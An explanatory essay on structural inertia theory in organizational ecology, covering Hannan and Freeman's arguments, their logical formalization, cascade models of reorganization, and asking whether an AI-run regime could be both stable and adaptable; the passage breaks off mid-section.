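# Structural inertia theory: why reliable organizations become inflexible, and whether a regime run by AI would

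## What does structural inertia theory say, and why ask it about regimes run by AI?

Structural inertia theory is an argument in the sociology of organizations about why firms, universities and public agencies seldom remake themselves, and how this affects their survival. The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman began developing it in *The Population Ecology of Organizations* in 1977 and published its best-known version in 1984. They argue that clients, funders and courts prefer organizations that are reliable, meaning that the quality and timing of what they deliver vary little, and accountable, meaning that they can document how they used resources and which rules and decisions led to an outcome. Organizations with these two properties tend to outlive others, but the same properties make them slow to change, so many die when the world around them shifts.

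The theory belongs to a field called organizational ecology, which borrows its models from population biology. The field studies populations of organizations. A population is all the organizations of one form within some boundary, such as the car makers of the United States or the restaurants of a city. A form is roughly a blueprint, the rules and procedures by which an organization turns money, labour and information into products and responses. An organization is born when someone founds it. According to *Organizational Ecology*, Carroll's (1984) review of the field's early work, it dies when it dissolves, disappears into another organization through a merger, or changes so radically that it is no longer the same kind of organization.

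### Selection and adaptation

By one count in Carroll's review, the American car industry had over 200 firms in 1910. By the 1970s, General Motors, Ford and Chrysler dominated it. One possible explanation is adaptation, in which existing organizations change to fit their environment. A few well-managed firms would have read the market well and adjusted, while the others failed to. Another possible explanation is selection, in which the population changes because some organizations die and others take their place. In that case, the survivors happened to have the form that the market of the time rewarded.

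Most organization theory before 1977 held that organizations adapt. Managers scan the environment for threats and opportunities, work out a strategy, and adjust the organization's structure to fit. Hannan and Freeman accepted that this happens but doubted that it explains much of the variety among organizations. They observed, for example, that a failing church does not turn itself into a shop. If pressures against change are that strong, they argued in their abstract, theorists need "models that depend on competition and selection in populations of organizations". Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, state the field's classical tenet that organizations face strong inertial pressures after they are founded, and that populations change largely through foundings and dissolutions.

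The model that Hannan and Freeman borrowed makes it clear how a population can come to fit its environment without any member of it learning anything. Let X₁ be the number of organizations of one form, K₁ the number that the environment could support, and r₁ the speed at which the population grows when it has plenty of room. A second form, with X₂ members, draws on some of the same resources. Then

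dX₁/dt = r₁X₁ (K₁ − X₁ − a₁₂X₂) / K₁

and a matching equation holds for X₂. The coefficient a₁₂ measures how much one extra organization of the second form cuts into the room left for the first. The two forms can coexist stably only if K₂/K₁ lies between a₂₁ and 1/a₁₂. When the forms compete weakly, with both coefficients at 0.5, that window runs from 0.5 to 2, which is generous. At 0.9 it has narrowed to between 0.9 and 1.11. At 1, where both forms need exactly the same things, it has closed, and the form that suits the environment less well disappears. Nobody in the model decides anything.

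The 1977 paper did not test this model, and according to AcaWiki's summary, *The population ecology of organizations*, it offered no empirical evidence for its theories. It did include some suggestive figures. Of the 500 largest American industrial firms on *Fortune* magazine's list in 1955, only 268 were still there in 1975. Mergers had absorbed 122, another 109 had dropped off, and one, which dealt in Cuban sugar, had gone into liquidation. A firm can drop off the list and still survive, so these figures are better evidence of turnover among the largest firms than of mortality.

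The sociologist Charles Perrow thought the approach applied only to small and unimportant organizations. He argued that large ones rarely die, and that society does not let schools and garbage collectors go out of business. He was wrong about schools, at least in the United States. Carroll cites a study of 516 colleges in 16 states, from before the Civil War to 1927, in which 412 had died. Perrow's point about size is harder to dismiss. Carroll replies that large firms do turn over if one waits long enough, and that most organizations are small anyway. The second point is true, but it doesn't fully address the concern of someone interested in the few very large ones.

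To compare such cases, ecologists use the death rate, which is the chance that an organization still alive dies in the next short period. Statisticians call this the hazard and define it as the probability that an organization alive at time t dies before t + Δ, divided by Δ, as Δ shrinks towards zero. The rate covers only organizations still alive because a population that has already lost most of its members will have few deaths even if each survivor is in great danger. Hannan and Freeman put the rate for small American firms at a little over 8% a year. Carroll reports that California had about 1,600 private colleges and training schools in 1983 and was losing about one a day, or roughly 23% a year, while gaining new ones at about the same pace. A form of organization can therefore persist for a long time even if its members die quickly, provided that people keep founding new ones.

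Hannan and Freeman note in a footnote that whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit being studied. Suppose a government closes a failing agency and opens a new one with a different design. This is selection among agencies, because one has replaced another, but it is adaptation by the government, which still exists and now does something differently. An organization with rigid parts can therefore be flexible as a whole if it can replace those parts.

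### Where the inertia comes from

The 1977 paper named eight sources of inertia, four inside the organization and four outside it. The first internal source is sunk cost, the money an organization has put into plant, equipment and specialized staff that it cannot easily turn to another use. Another is poor information, since leaders never get close to a full account of what goes on in their units or of the conditions those units face.

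Hannan and Freeman gave more weight to internal politics. Because resources are limited, nearly any reorganization moves some from one unit to another, and the losing coalition resists. The benefits of reorganizing are usually general and come late, whereas the political damage falls on particular people at once, so leaders often drop the plan before the benefits arrive.

The last internal source is precedent. Once members have agreed on how they do things and who has authority over what, opponents of change can appeal to that agreement as a matter of principle, which is more respectable than defending a budget. The agreement also prevents members from seriously considering some options. When student numbers fall, few research universities seriously think about giving up teaching, though on financial grounds alone it might be worth considering.

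Outside the organization, legal and fiscal barriers restrict entry into new fields and exit from old ones. Economists mostly discuss barriers to entry, but Hannan and Freeman thought barriers to exit were just as interesting, since political decisions can prevent a firm from abandoning an activity. Information about the environment is also expensive to gather, especially in turbulent times, when the organization needs it most. Legitimacy is another constraint, because public acceptance of an organization as a proper example of its kind is an asset that it may lose by changing. For example, a state university that dropped its undergraduate programmes would save money but lose much of its claim to the legislature's support.

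Hannan and Freeman called the eighth source the problem of collective rationality. Even if one organization could work out the best response to a new situation, that response might stop being the best once all its competitors had adopted it. Unlike the other sources, this is a reason why change might not help, and it leaves open whether change is hard.

### Slow compared with what?

In 1984 Hannan and Freeman made the idea more precise. In their definition, an organization has structural inertia when it reorganizes much more slowly than its environment changes. An inert organization can therefore still change, and the same organization can be inert in one setting and nimble in another.

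One of their examples was the semiconductor industry, where technology had been changing very fast for two decades. Firms that would have looked remarkably flexible in most other industries could not reorganize quickly enough to keep up, so by this definition they were inert. Another example was IBM, which dominated the market for large computers but started selling small ones only after newer firms had shown that people would buy them. IBM went on to sell a great many small computers, but a company with less money might not have survived being so late.

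Hannan and Freeman had already made this comparison of speeds in their 1977 paper, when they discussed specialists and generalists. A specialist organization does very well in one set of conditions and badly in others. A generalist does tolerably in many, but to do so it must keep spare capacity (idle funds, overqualified staff) that looks wasteful when conditions are steady. Using a model from the biologist Richard Levins, Hannan and Freeman found that uncertain conditions do not always favor the generalist. Suppose conditions flip unpredictably between two states that demand very different things. If each state is brief compared with the life of an organization, the specialist wins because it can survive the bad periods, while an organization that tried to adjust to every flip would spend most of its time reorganizing. If each state lasts a long time, the generalist wins because the specialist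 may die before conditions improve. In 1990, Singh and Lumsden judged that the available data agreed with these predictions but that there was too little of it.

So flexibility has a cost, and whether it is worth paying depends on how fast the world changes and for how long.

The theory applies only to what Hannan and Freeman called an organization's core features: its stated goals, form of authority, basic technology, and broad strategy for winning clients and resources. Everything else is peripheral. The teaching note *Organizational Ecology*, which shares its title with Carroll's review, treats this restriction and the relative definition of inertia as the two assumptions a reader most needs to keep in mind. Without them, a change as minor as buying new office software would seem to refute the theory.

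Hannan and Freeman used a university to illustrate the difference between peripheral and core features. Textbooks are peripheral, and teachers change them often to keep up with their subjects. Persuading the same teachers to give up the liberal arts for vocational training would be much harder, because the curriculum is core. Staff, students and the public see it as part of what the university is. It is also a basis for dividing up money and posts, so classics professors would have good reason to resist the change.

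From here on, "environmental shift" means a change in conditions large enough that an organization's core features no longer fit. A university would face an environmental shift if nobody wanted a liberal education, but not if textbook prices rose.

### Regimes and AI

A government is also an organization, or a large group of them. It has stated goals, a form of authority, a basic technology of administration and coercion, and some way of securing revenue and obedience. People have always done most of the work of governing. A regime run by AI would be a government in which AI systems carry out most of the administration, policing and defence, whether a dictator, an elected parliament or an AI system sets its goals.

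This old sociological theory is worth applying to a regime run by AI because several of its eight sources of inertia look like facts about human staff. Coalitions defend their budgets because people have careers. Leaders know little about their own organizations partly because subordinates are many, busy and not always candid. Specialized staff are a sunk cost because retraining people takes years. AI systems may not have these problems, or not to the same degree. Other sources of inertia seem not to depend on who does the work. Law would still restrict what an agency may do, the public could withdraw its acceptance, and a clever response could fail once every rival copied it.

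The question also bears on a worry about the long-term future called lock-in, a state in which some important feature of society has become very likely to last for a very long time. The LessWrong post *what is lock in* collects several similar definitions. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a single decision-making agency at the highest level of world order, made up of advanced AI and with values that do not change over time. Some writers think AI could let institutions last for millions of years. Structural inertia theory complicates that idea because it distinguishes being hard to change from being likely to last. A rigid organization keeps its core features for as long as it exists, but if the theory is right, its rigidity also destroys it when conditions change, and those features are lost.

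A regime built to last would presumably want to hold a few things fixed, above all its goals and who is in charge, while changing everything else as quickly as circumstances required. Human organizations seem to be bad at this, for the reasons Hannan and Freeman listed. If reliable organizations die because they are rigid, a regime designed to be permanent might die the same way, however carefully its founders had built it, unless AI allows it to be both steady and changeable.

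## Why would selection for reliability produce inflexible organizations?

Hannan and Freeman gave reasons for inertia in 1977, but their approach still assumed it. They needed the assumption because births and deaths can explain the mix of organizations only if most organizations keep the form they were born with. Péli, Bruggeman and colleagues wrote in *Logische formalisering in de sociale wetenschappen* (1993) that without this stability, rabbits could turn into foxes and nuclear power stations into grocers.

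In their 1984 paper, *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change*, Hannan and Freeman tried to derive the premise from other claims. In *Research*, an account of his own work, Hannan writes that the premise became a theorem.

1. Assumption 1: selection in modern societies favours organizations that are reliable and accountable.
2. Assumption 2: an organization can be reliable and accountable only if its structure is highly reproducible.
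3. Assumption 3: a highly reproducible structure resists change.
4. Theorem 1: selection therefore favours organizations with high inertia.

A structure is reproducible if it is nearly the same today as it was yesterday, with the same roles, lines of authority and channels of communication. Selection "favours" a property when organizations with it die at a lower rate than organizations without it, so that its share of the population grows. Nobody has to want inertia for this to happen, because it is a by-product of clients wanting their orders to arrive. To begin with, the argument requires only that some structures in the population are more reproducible than others and that enough organizations die for the difference to matter.

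### What clients, investors and courts ask for

Hannan and Freeman defined reliability as low variance in performance, whatever the average, so an organization can be both reliable and mediocre. Suppose a factory can buy a part from two suppliers. One always takes about ten days. The other usually takes five, but one order in five takes twenty, which makes its average eight. A factory that has to stop its line whenever the part is missing may well buy from the slower supplier. Hannan and Freeman thought that, because the future is uncertain, members, investors and clients will often likewise give up a good deal to be sure of getting something of acceptable quality when they need it.

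Structural inertia theory compares organizations with ad hoc groups, which people put together for one task and then dissolve. An ad hoc group may do a particular job better or more cheaply. But the results of ad hoc groups vary more than those of organizations, both from one group to another and over time.

For Hannan and Freeman, an organization can mislead the public about a fiasco and still be accountable, so long as it can tell a consistent story in which proper procedures existed and led to its decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) give the example of medicine, where a care provider must be able to show that its doctors followed accepted forms of treatment.

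Everyone who commits something to an organization has a reason to check how it is run. Recruits want to know that careers follow some rule. Investors want to know where their money went, and Hannan and Freeman trace the American accounting profession to British investors who wanted assurances about the railways they had financed. The checks are severe while founders are still gathering money and people, and again when resources shrink, because members and clients who overlooked waste in good years stop overlooking it once their budgets or services are cut.

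This argument applies only "in modern societies." Assumption 1 may be false where a patron judges an organization by its loyalty and never looks at its books.

### Two ways of staying the same

A group that had to decide every morning who does what and who may give orders to whom could hardly deliver on time or explain later what it had done. Hannan and Freeman described two ways organizations avoid this.

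One reason is institutionalization, in which members come to take the organization's purposes and lines of authority for granted and, in time, value them for their own sake. This makes collective action easier because people stop arguing about fundamentals. But members who have grown attached to their departments treat a merger of two departments as a moral and political question rather than a technical one, and the dispute slows the change even if the opponents lose.

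The other way is to build standardized routines, patterns of activity that members can repeat without working them out each time. Hannan and Freeman took this idea from the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter, who thought of routines as an organization's memory. Routines fade unless people practise them. A new structure needs new routines, and the old ones fade while people learn the new ones. An organization can keep several sets of routines in practice, as armies do when they train for war in peacetime, but that is expensive.

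The argument depends most on Assumption 3, that reproducible structures resist change. It is easy to believe that clients prefer reliable suppliers, and fairly easy to believe that reliable suppliers need stable structures. But a structure may stay the same from day to day because nobody has changed it, which doesn't make it hard to change. A computer program, for example, runs the same way every day until someone edits it, and then runs the new version just as consistently.

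Hannan and Freeman support Assumption 3 by arguing that people grow attached to arrangements, and that they learn collective skills slowly and lose them quickly. This is a good reason to expect reproducibility and inertia to go together in organizations made of people, but it does not prove that they must, since the definitions of the two terms do not require it. Anyone who thinks AI would let a regime be both steady and changeable is in effect denying Assumption 3 for organizations whose work AI does.

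### Older and larger organizations

Hannan and Freeman also assumed that reproducibility rises steadily with age. As Singh and Lumsden summarize the reasoning, members learn their jobs, learn to coordinate and absorb the organization's ways, while outsiders come to accept it as legitimate and build lasting ties with it. If reproducibility brings inertia, inertia also rises with age (Theorem 2). If inert organizations survive longer, death rates fall with age (Theorem 3).

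Theorem 3 matches a pattern that the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe described in 1965 as the liability of newness. He argued that people in a new organization have to learn unfamiliar roles and spend time coordinating them, and that the organization has to win clients from rivals those clients already know. This explanation doesn't involve inertia, but it also predicts that death rates fall with age, so a falling death rate is weak evidence for the inertia argument.

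A death rate that falls with age may not even show that any organization becomes safer as it ages. Suppose half of all new firms have a 40% chance of dying each year and the other half have a 5% chance. The overall death rate is 22.5% in the first year. By the sixth year it has dropped to about 8% because most of the high-risk firms have gone, though no firm's own risk has changed. Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan still found a decline with age after allowing for hidden differences of this kind, but Hannan reports that a later study, which controlled for changes in size, found that death rates rose with age.

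Hannan and Freeman assumed that inertia rises with size within each class of organizations and that death rates fall with size. They never explained what a "class" is, and Péli and colleagues write that they themselves do not know. A very small firm may be little more than an extension of its owner's will and can change course when the owner does, but only until the owner has to delegate.

The remaining assumptions are that attempting to reorganize makes an organization less reliable and exposes it again to the dangers of being new, that the risk of death grows the longer reorganization lasts, and that complexity prolongs it. Hannan and Freeman concluded that attempts at reorganization raise death rates (Theorem 4) and that complexity increases this risk (Theorem 5).

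The ten assumptions do not include a change in the environment. Taken alone, the five theorems make inertia look like a pure advantage, because they imply that inert organizations live longer and become safer with age. The claim that rigid organizations die when conditions shift comes instead from the relative definition of inertia, combined with the 1977 argument about competition between forms.

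### Does the conclusion follow?

Hannan and Freeman wrote their argument in ordinary English, with numbered assumptions and theorems. In *A Logical Approach to Formalizing Organizational Ecology* (1994), Péli and colleagues translated it into first-order logic, the standard formal language for statements about objects, their properties and their relations. They found that Theorem 1 does not follow from the assumptions as written.

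The assumptions imply that reliable and accountable organizations are inert, but not that inert organizations survive longer. An organization may be inert for some other reason, such as having spent heavily on equipment that is now obsolete, and the assumptions don't imply anything about how long it will survive. Similarly, champion swimmers win races and are often tired from training, but it doesn't follow that tired people win races. Another critic, Young, had noticed this gap in 1988.

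Péli and colleagues repaired the argument by making two of its links run both ways. Of any two organizations, the one with the more reproducible structure must now be the more reliable and accountable, and vice versa. It must also be the more inert, and vice versa, and Theorem 1 then follows. Péli and colleagues were fairly comfortable with the two-way link between reproducibility and reliability but less sure that the one between reproducibility and inertia was in the spirit of the theory.

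The drawback is that the theory now covers fewer organizations. It no longer applies where structure is highly reproducible and performance is poor. Péli and colleagues give the example of the totalitarian bureaucracy, which may grow more reproducible and less reliable at the same time, so this gap matters to anyone studying regimes. They add that one could argue that societies with such bureaucracies are not "modern" in the intended sense, in which case the theory never covered them.

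The theorem nearly holds without repair if it is read more mildly, as a claim about shares of a population, which are what selection changes. Péli and colleagues stated it as a claim about any pair of organizations. Suppose that 40 of 100 organizations are reliable and all 40 are inert, while 20 of the 60 unreliable ones are also inert. Over ten years, 90% of the reliable organizations survive, as do half of the unreliable ones, whether inert or not. Then 46 of the 60 inert organizations survive, compared with 20 of the 40 flexible ones. The inert share of the population rises from 60% to about 70%, even though inertia itself didn't help any organization survive. The result can fail, however, if many organizations are both inert and unreliable and die much faster than the flexible ones.

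The other defects were smaller. Read literally, the 1984 assumptions contradict one another, because they say that reliability rises with age and also that it falls during a reorganization. Péli and colleagues removed the contradiction by applying the age assumption only to periods without reorganization. Theorem 2 does follow, but only with Assumption 3, which Hannan and Freeman had not cited for it. Theorem 4 requires the assumption that reorganization lowers accountability as well as reliability. Theorem 5 requires a further assumption, that complex organizations are no more likely than simpler ones to survive while reorganizing.

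The computer scientist Jaap Kamps later gave a version of the repaired theory to a program that derives consequences automatically. *A Logical Approach to Computational Theory Building* (Kamps 2000) reports that the program derived seventeen theorems, twelve more than the original paper. One is that larger organizations have better chances of survival, which Hannan and Freeman had unnecessarily added as a separate assumption. Another is that an organization cannot shrink unless it reorganizes. If inertia rises with both age and size, an organization that got smaller as it aged would have to become both more and less inert. Kamps concluded that the theory must treat any shrinking as a reorganization, which gives the word a much broader meaning than usual.

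The program also showed that, among organizations not currently reorganizing, reliability, reproducibility and inertia always rank organizations in the same order. Kamps notes that Hannan and Freeman had not intended these to be equivalent. But half of the equivalence was already in the original theory, where, as in the repaired version, an organization that is more reliable and accountable than its rival cannot also be more flexible. Because the theory rules out such organizations by assumption, finding out whether any exist requires observation.

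Hannan himself worked on formalizing the theory in logic. *Back to inertia* (Péli, Pólos and Hannan, 2000) examined what alternative styles of formalization imply for the theory. In *Hannan, M*, a note on his 2000–01 fellowship at NIAS, a Dutch research institute, he reports that he and his collaborators tried many formal languages before finding promising ones, and that they then proved the key theorems of both parts of inertia theory.

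In a later version of the theory, *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pólos and Carroll (2004) prove that the median level of inertia rises over time in a closed population, meaning one that no new organizations enter. They build on a model in which one change inside an organization sets off others, so the result no longer depends on the three assumptions of 1984. It still depends on other assumptions, and the proof doesn't show how far real organizations satisfy them.

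### Constant change and managers' choices

The organization theorist James March thought the picture of rigid organizations was wrong. In *Footnotes to Organizational Change* (1981), he argued that organizations change all the time, routinely and easily, in response to what happens around them, but seldom change as someone directs. On his reading, when a reform fails, the staff have usually reworked the instructions, often imaginatively.

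Hannan and Freeman agreed that much in an organization does change, but their theory concerns only the core features. Even if those change, selection still determines which organizations last, provided the changes are unrelated to what the environment requires.

This seems right as an answer about survival. But March's point also matters to someone who wants to keep an organization's goals fixed, because they have to worry about changes that nobody ordered as well as about rigidity. The 1984 theory is little help with such changes.

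Ecologists themselves have since given adaptation a larger role in their theories. Red Queen theory describes populations that change because existing organizations keep adapting. In *Fit by Founding, Fit by Adaptation*, Péli (2009) found that some conclusions of Red Queen theory contradicted those of inertia theory. He reconciled the two by refining the concepts of environmental change and adaptation.

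Another complaint was that the approach left managers nothing to do. A year before the new version appeared, *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) sorted the field into four views and described the manager's role in the natural selection view as "inactive", or at most symbolic.

Astley and Van de Ven contrast this with the strategic choice view, which they trace to John Child's 1972 work. On that view, people in power have real latitude to design a structure for political reasons as much as technical ones. They can also change the environment by negotiating with others until it suits their aims. Some theorists add that organizations acting together can build networks and rules that shield all of them from outside conditions. Astley and Van de Ven don't choose among the views because they think each captures something the others miss.

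Hannan and Freeman argued in 1984 that selection models can apply even when managers make plans. The models require only that the link between people's actions and the outcomes be random on average, which can be true even of intelligent plans when the world is very uncertain. An organization may survive a major reorganization and then find that the conditions it was preparing for no longer exist.

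This reply is convincing for a small firm in a crowded market, but less so for a very large firm that can shape its market or a government that writes the laws its own agencies work under. It also depends on poor foresight, because the better an organization can predict both its surroundings and the effects of reorganizing, the less random the match will be.

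## Why does reorganizing cost so much?

The effects of a reorganization are hard to predict partly because it seldom stays in the department where it began. If a head office changes how it classifies customers, the sales department has to rewrite its contracts, and the new contracts may promise deliveries that the warehouse cannot make. Hannan, Pólos and Carroll modeled this process in *Cascading Organizational Change* (2003). In 1984, Hannan and Freeman had assumed that complexity prolongs a reorganization and that an organization's risk of death grows the longer the reorganization lasts. The 2003 model was meant to derive both claims from how an organization's parts depend on one another.

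### How one change forces others

The model treats an organization's formal structure as a set of rules that define its units (departments, divisions, teams) and settle matters such as who has authority over whom and how to keep the accounts. It includes only rules that carry strong sanctions. One unit constrains another if the first unit's choices become rules that the second must follow.

A cascade starts when a unit changes its own structure, for whatever reason. Some of the units below it, which had been obeying all their rules, are then in breach of a new one. Hannan and colleagues assume that people in these units look for a local remedy and stop at the first simple one, even if a more distant remedy would have served the organization better. That remedy may put units further down in breach, and they have to find remedies of their own. The cascade ends when a remedy puts no other unit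 in breach. Going back is often impossible, because the constraints tend to run downwards and a unit at the bottom cannot make the top reverse its decision.

Forgotten rules can make a cascade longer. Many rules apply only under certain conditions, and people forget them if those conditions never arise. Suppose a hospital requires a second night doctor on any ward with more than 40 beds, but no ward has ever been that large. If the hospital merges two wards of 25 beds each, it needs a second night doctor whom nobody budgeted for.

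The new model also redefined major change. The 1984 theory had a fixed list of four core features and treated the organization chart as fairly easy to alter. By 2003 Hannan and his co-authors thought the list was unfounded. In the new model, a change to any feature is major if it sets off a long cascade. Redrawing the organization chart can therefore be as serious as adopting a new technology.

### Counting the forced changes

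Let p be the chance that a change in one unit forces a change in a unit directly below it. Suppose an organization has a head office, a sales department and a warehouse, and the head office reorganizes.

If the head office constrains sales and the warehouse separately, a change at the head office forces each to change with probability p, so the expected number of forced changes is 2p. In a chain, the head office constrains sales and sales constrains the warehouse. Sales has to change with probability p, and the warehouse with probability p², because it has to change only if sales did and that change carried over. The expected number is then p + p². If the head office constrains both and sales also constrains the warehouse, the expected number is 2p + p², counting the warehouse twice if both the head office and sales force it to change.

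The model's other quantity is viscosity, the typical time one unit needs to adjust to a change elsewhere. Multiplying viscosity by the number of forced changes gives the expected time spent reorganizing. The table uses p = 0.5 and a viscosity of 4 weeks.

| Who constrains whom | Forced changes after the head office reorganizes | With p = 0.5 | Time spent reorganizing | Average forced changes over all three starting units |
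|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head office constrains sales and warehouse separately | 2p | 1 | 4 unit-weeks | 0.33 |
| Head office constrains sales, sales constrains warehouse | p + p² | 0.75 | 3 unit-weeks | 0.42 |
| Head office constrains both, sales also constrains warehouse | 2p + p² | 1.25 | 5 unit-weeks | 0.58 |

A unit-week is one week that one unit spends reorganizing. The totals add up the time of all units, including those that work in parallel, so they can differ from calendar time. Suppose that every possible forced change happens and each takes four weeks. In the first organization, sales and the warehouse work at the same time, so they use 8 unit-weeks but finish in 4 weeks. The chain also uses 8 unit-weeks but takes 8 weeks, because the warehouse cannot start until sales has finished. Hannan and colleagues see a case for either measure, since disruption should grow with the total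 and a long reorganization is disruptive too. They mostly use the total because it is easier to handle in a model built from single units.

The last column of the table shows what they call intricacy, the expected number of forced changes when the change begins in a randomly chosen unit. It measures how densely the units constrain one another. On average, the chain forces fewer changes than the first pattern if the head office starts the change, but more if the starting unit is random, because the chain's middle unit can also force a change. The text of the 2003 paper describes the top of the chain as more central than the top of the first pattern, but the paper's formulas give the opposite result whenever p is below 1.

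For larger organizations, the constraints go into a table R, with a 1 wherever the row unit constrains the column unit and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying R by itself counts the routes of two steps, doing it again counts the routes of three, and so on. The expected number of forced changes for each possible starting unit is then

c = pR·1 + p²R²·1 + p³R³·1 + …

where 1 stands for a column of ones.

With three units, the patterns differ little, but the gap grows quickly with size. If a head office constrains ten other units separately and p is still 0.5, a change at the head office forces 5 more changes on average. If all eleven units form a chain, the average is just under 1, because most cascades stop after a step or two. If the units are ranked and each one constrains every unit below it, the average is (1 + p)¹⁰ − 1, which is about 57 forced changes, or 227 unit-weeks. Dense connections do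 little harm when changes seldom carry over. If p falls to 0.1, the average for the ranked units is only 1.6 forced changes.

The figure of 57 means that the average unit has to adjust nearly six times. It holds only if two overlapping adjustments take as long as the same two done separately. A unit that waited until everything above it had settled might need to adjust only once, in which case 57 is far too high.

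In these examples, units constrain only the units below them. If three units each constrain the other two instead, the formula gives an expected amount of reorganizing of 2p + 4p² + 8p³ + …. This sum is infinite once p reaches 0.5, because each forced change then forces at least one more on average.

Hannan and colleagues say they made several assumptions for convenience and expect later work to relax them. In their model, p is the same for every pair of units, every forced change takes the same expected time, and every unit is equally likely to start a cascade. They admit that it might be more natural to assume that most changes begin near the top. Cascades that begin there tend to be longer, so treating every unit as equally likely to start one probably leads the model to underestimate how long reorganizing takes.

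### From lost time to a higher death rate

People who are busy reorganizing give customers less attention. When Hewlett-Packard spun off Agilent Technologies, its chief executive warned the units involved to "keep the plane flying". He was thinking of early pilots who became so absorbed in a warning light that they forgot to fly the plane, and crashed.

In the model, opportunities reach an organization at a steady rate, spread evenly over its units, and a unit is more likely to miss one while it is reorganizing. Suppose the three-unit organization gets six opportunities a week, two for each unit, and that a unit misses 10% of its opportunities normally and 40% while it reorganizes. Each unit-week of reorganizing then adds 0.6 missed opportunities, so the cascades in the table add 2.4, 1.8 and 3.

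Hannan and colleagues also assume that if one of two equally rich organizations misses more opportunities, its resources should grow more slowly. They further assume that an organization with fewer resources has a higher death rate, because it has less to fall back on when something goes wrong. They conclude that the rise in the death rate after a change grows with intricacy multiplied by viscosity, so an organization twice as intricate as its rival faces no greater added risk if its units adjust twice as fast.

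The conclusion gives the direction of the effect but not its size. The model doesn't specify how much a missed opportunity harms an organization or how much protection a given stock of resources provides, so three missed opportunities might matter a great deal or hardly at all. The model also implies that the death rate climbs until the cascade is over, whereas most studies find that it jumps at the time of the change and then declines. Hannan and colleagues suspect that the findings differ from the model because the studies record a single change and never observe the cascade around it.

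### General Motors after 1920

In 1920 General Motors was a loose collection of businesses. According to American Heritage, its founder, Billy Durant, had brought it close to collapse, and Alfred Sloan saved it with a plan for a general office that would supervise the divisions and gather accurate, uniform data.

The plan's principle was a middle course between central command and leaving the divisions alone, but it settled few of the details. Sloan wrote in his memoir that the actual division of responsibilities "could not be deduced by a process of logic" from the plan. Hannan and colleagues recount that the company then had to change its product policy, financial policy and means of coordination to make them consistent with the new structure, and they call this kind of follow-on change a cascade.

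Under the model, the cascade should have hurt General Motors, but the company overtook Ford in the late 1920s and stayed profitable into the 1970s. Hannan and colleagues cite another remark by Sloan, that the company would have ended up in a different position if its competitors, including Ford, had not also made large mistakes. They add that the car market was growing so fast that the main competitors were plausibly all suffering from reorganizations at once. That may be true, but they offer it to explain away a result that doesn't fit their model. The case is decent evidence that one change forces others, but not that such a cascade endangers a firm.

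Sloan's memoir is also a doubtful source. In *The Struggle for Control of the Modern Corporation*, the sociologist Freeland compared it with internal memos and documents from a federal antitrust suit. In the memoir, Sloan endorsed keeping division managers off policy committees and described departures from this as exceptions. But in a 1945 letter, he praised a policy committee on which every division was represented directly or indirectly, and said he could not imagine a more scientific arrangement.

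The documents also show a political fight, lasting decades, over whether division managers should take part in planning. The chemical company Du Pont, which owned about a quarter of the voting stock, wanted the textbook structure, in which headquarters did the planning and the divisions ran daily operations. Sloan and his colleagues wanted division managers to be included. The textbook structure lasted only briefly in the 1920s. In 1958, after its most profitable decade, General Motors adopted a strict version that shut division managers out of planning. Freeland thinks the resentment this caused played a key part in the company's later decline. Foreign competition and the 1973 oil embargo also hurt the company, so it is hard to know how much the resentment mattered.

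None of this fits easily into the cascade model, where a unit that violates a new rule looks for a way to comply, because some people at General Motors were trying to get the rule changed back. Freeland argues that executives cannot run a complex firm by orders and penalties alone, because they always need some consent from the people below them. If so, the time a unit takes to adjust depends on whether its managers accept the change. Viscosity then isn't a fixed property of an organization, since the same departments might adjust to one reorganization within weeks and resist another for years.

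### Changes that leaders do not foresee

In a companion paper, also from 2003, the same three authors argued that leaders begin reorganizations that aren't worth it because they often cannot see the whole cascade of changes that will follow. They called this opacity and measured it as the expected number of forced changes inside the organization minus the number that the unit starting the reorganization could have foreseen.

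If the head office in the chain doesn't know that sales constrains the warehouse, it foresees 0.5 forced changes and plans for 2 unit-weeks of work, but the expected number of changes is 0.75. The companion paper also assumes that an unforeseen change takes longer than a foreseen one, because nobody has planned for it and people cannot start on it early. If an unforeseen change takes 8 weeks and a foreseen one takes 4, the expected total is 4 unit-weeks, twice the plan. A reorganization worth 3 unit-weeks of work would then look worthwhile in advance but result in a loss. In the dense organization with ten units under the head office, the head office would foresee only 5 of the 57 forced changes if it knew only its own direct links.

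These errors don't cancel out, because overlooking a connection can only make the estimate too low. Leaders in an opaque organization will therefore be too keen on reorganizing, even if they are careful and honest. They could learn from earlier reorganizations to add a margin, as an experienced builder does, but the model doesn't include such learning.

The companion paper's main example is Barings, an old London merchant bank that had let its Asian securities business run almost independently. In 1992 Barings decided to merge that business into the bank over three years. The merger left many people unsure who reported to whom, and the bank's controls were out of date. Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, hid his growing losses until they bankrupted Barings in February 1995. Inspectors in Singapore partly blamed the confusion caused by the reorganization. But Leeson was also in charge of settling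 his own trades, which no securities firm should ever allow, so the reorganization was probably only one of the causes.

### Why inertia spreads through a population

Hannan and colleagues relied on these costs in their 2004 theorem that median inertia, meaning a lasting resistance to changing the formal structure, rises in a closed population. Organizations that resist such changes set off fewer cascades of further change. Those that reorganize readily keep incurring costs that their leaders did not foresee, and more of them die. The survivors are therefore more rigid on average than the original population.

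The same theory implies that selection favours inertia more strongly where intricacy and opacity are high, because a change then sets off more work and people foresee less of it. It also implies that selection favours inertia less strongly where the culture is restrictive, meaning that members would reject many of the structures the official rules allow. This is surprising, since the companion paper argues that a restrictive culture makes reorganizing slower and more dangerous. Perhaps such a culture stops even the flexible organizations from attempting much change, which would leave less difference between them and the rigid ones.

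Two conditions limit the theorem. In most real populations, people keep founding new organizations, and if these are flexible, the median may not rise. The argument also depends heavily on leaders' poor foresight. If leaders could foresee the whole cascade, they would reject reorganizations that would do more harm than good, and the ability to reorganize would be much less of a handicap.

### The benefits of the new structure

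The cascade model counts the opportunities an organization misses while reorganizing, but leaves out the benefits of the new structure, which could offset them. Hannan and colleagues don't deny that a change may improve an organization. They also leave out politics, learning and people's moral attachment to existing arrangements, all of which they think delay or prevent change in practice. Politics and moral attachment would presumably make the losses from reorganizing larger than the model implies, while learning could make them larger or smaller.

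Parker and van Witteloostuijn, in *Reorganizational Proliferation*, built a later model that includes the benefits. In each period managers choose how much to reorganize. In slightly simplified notation, they try to make this sum as large as possible:

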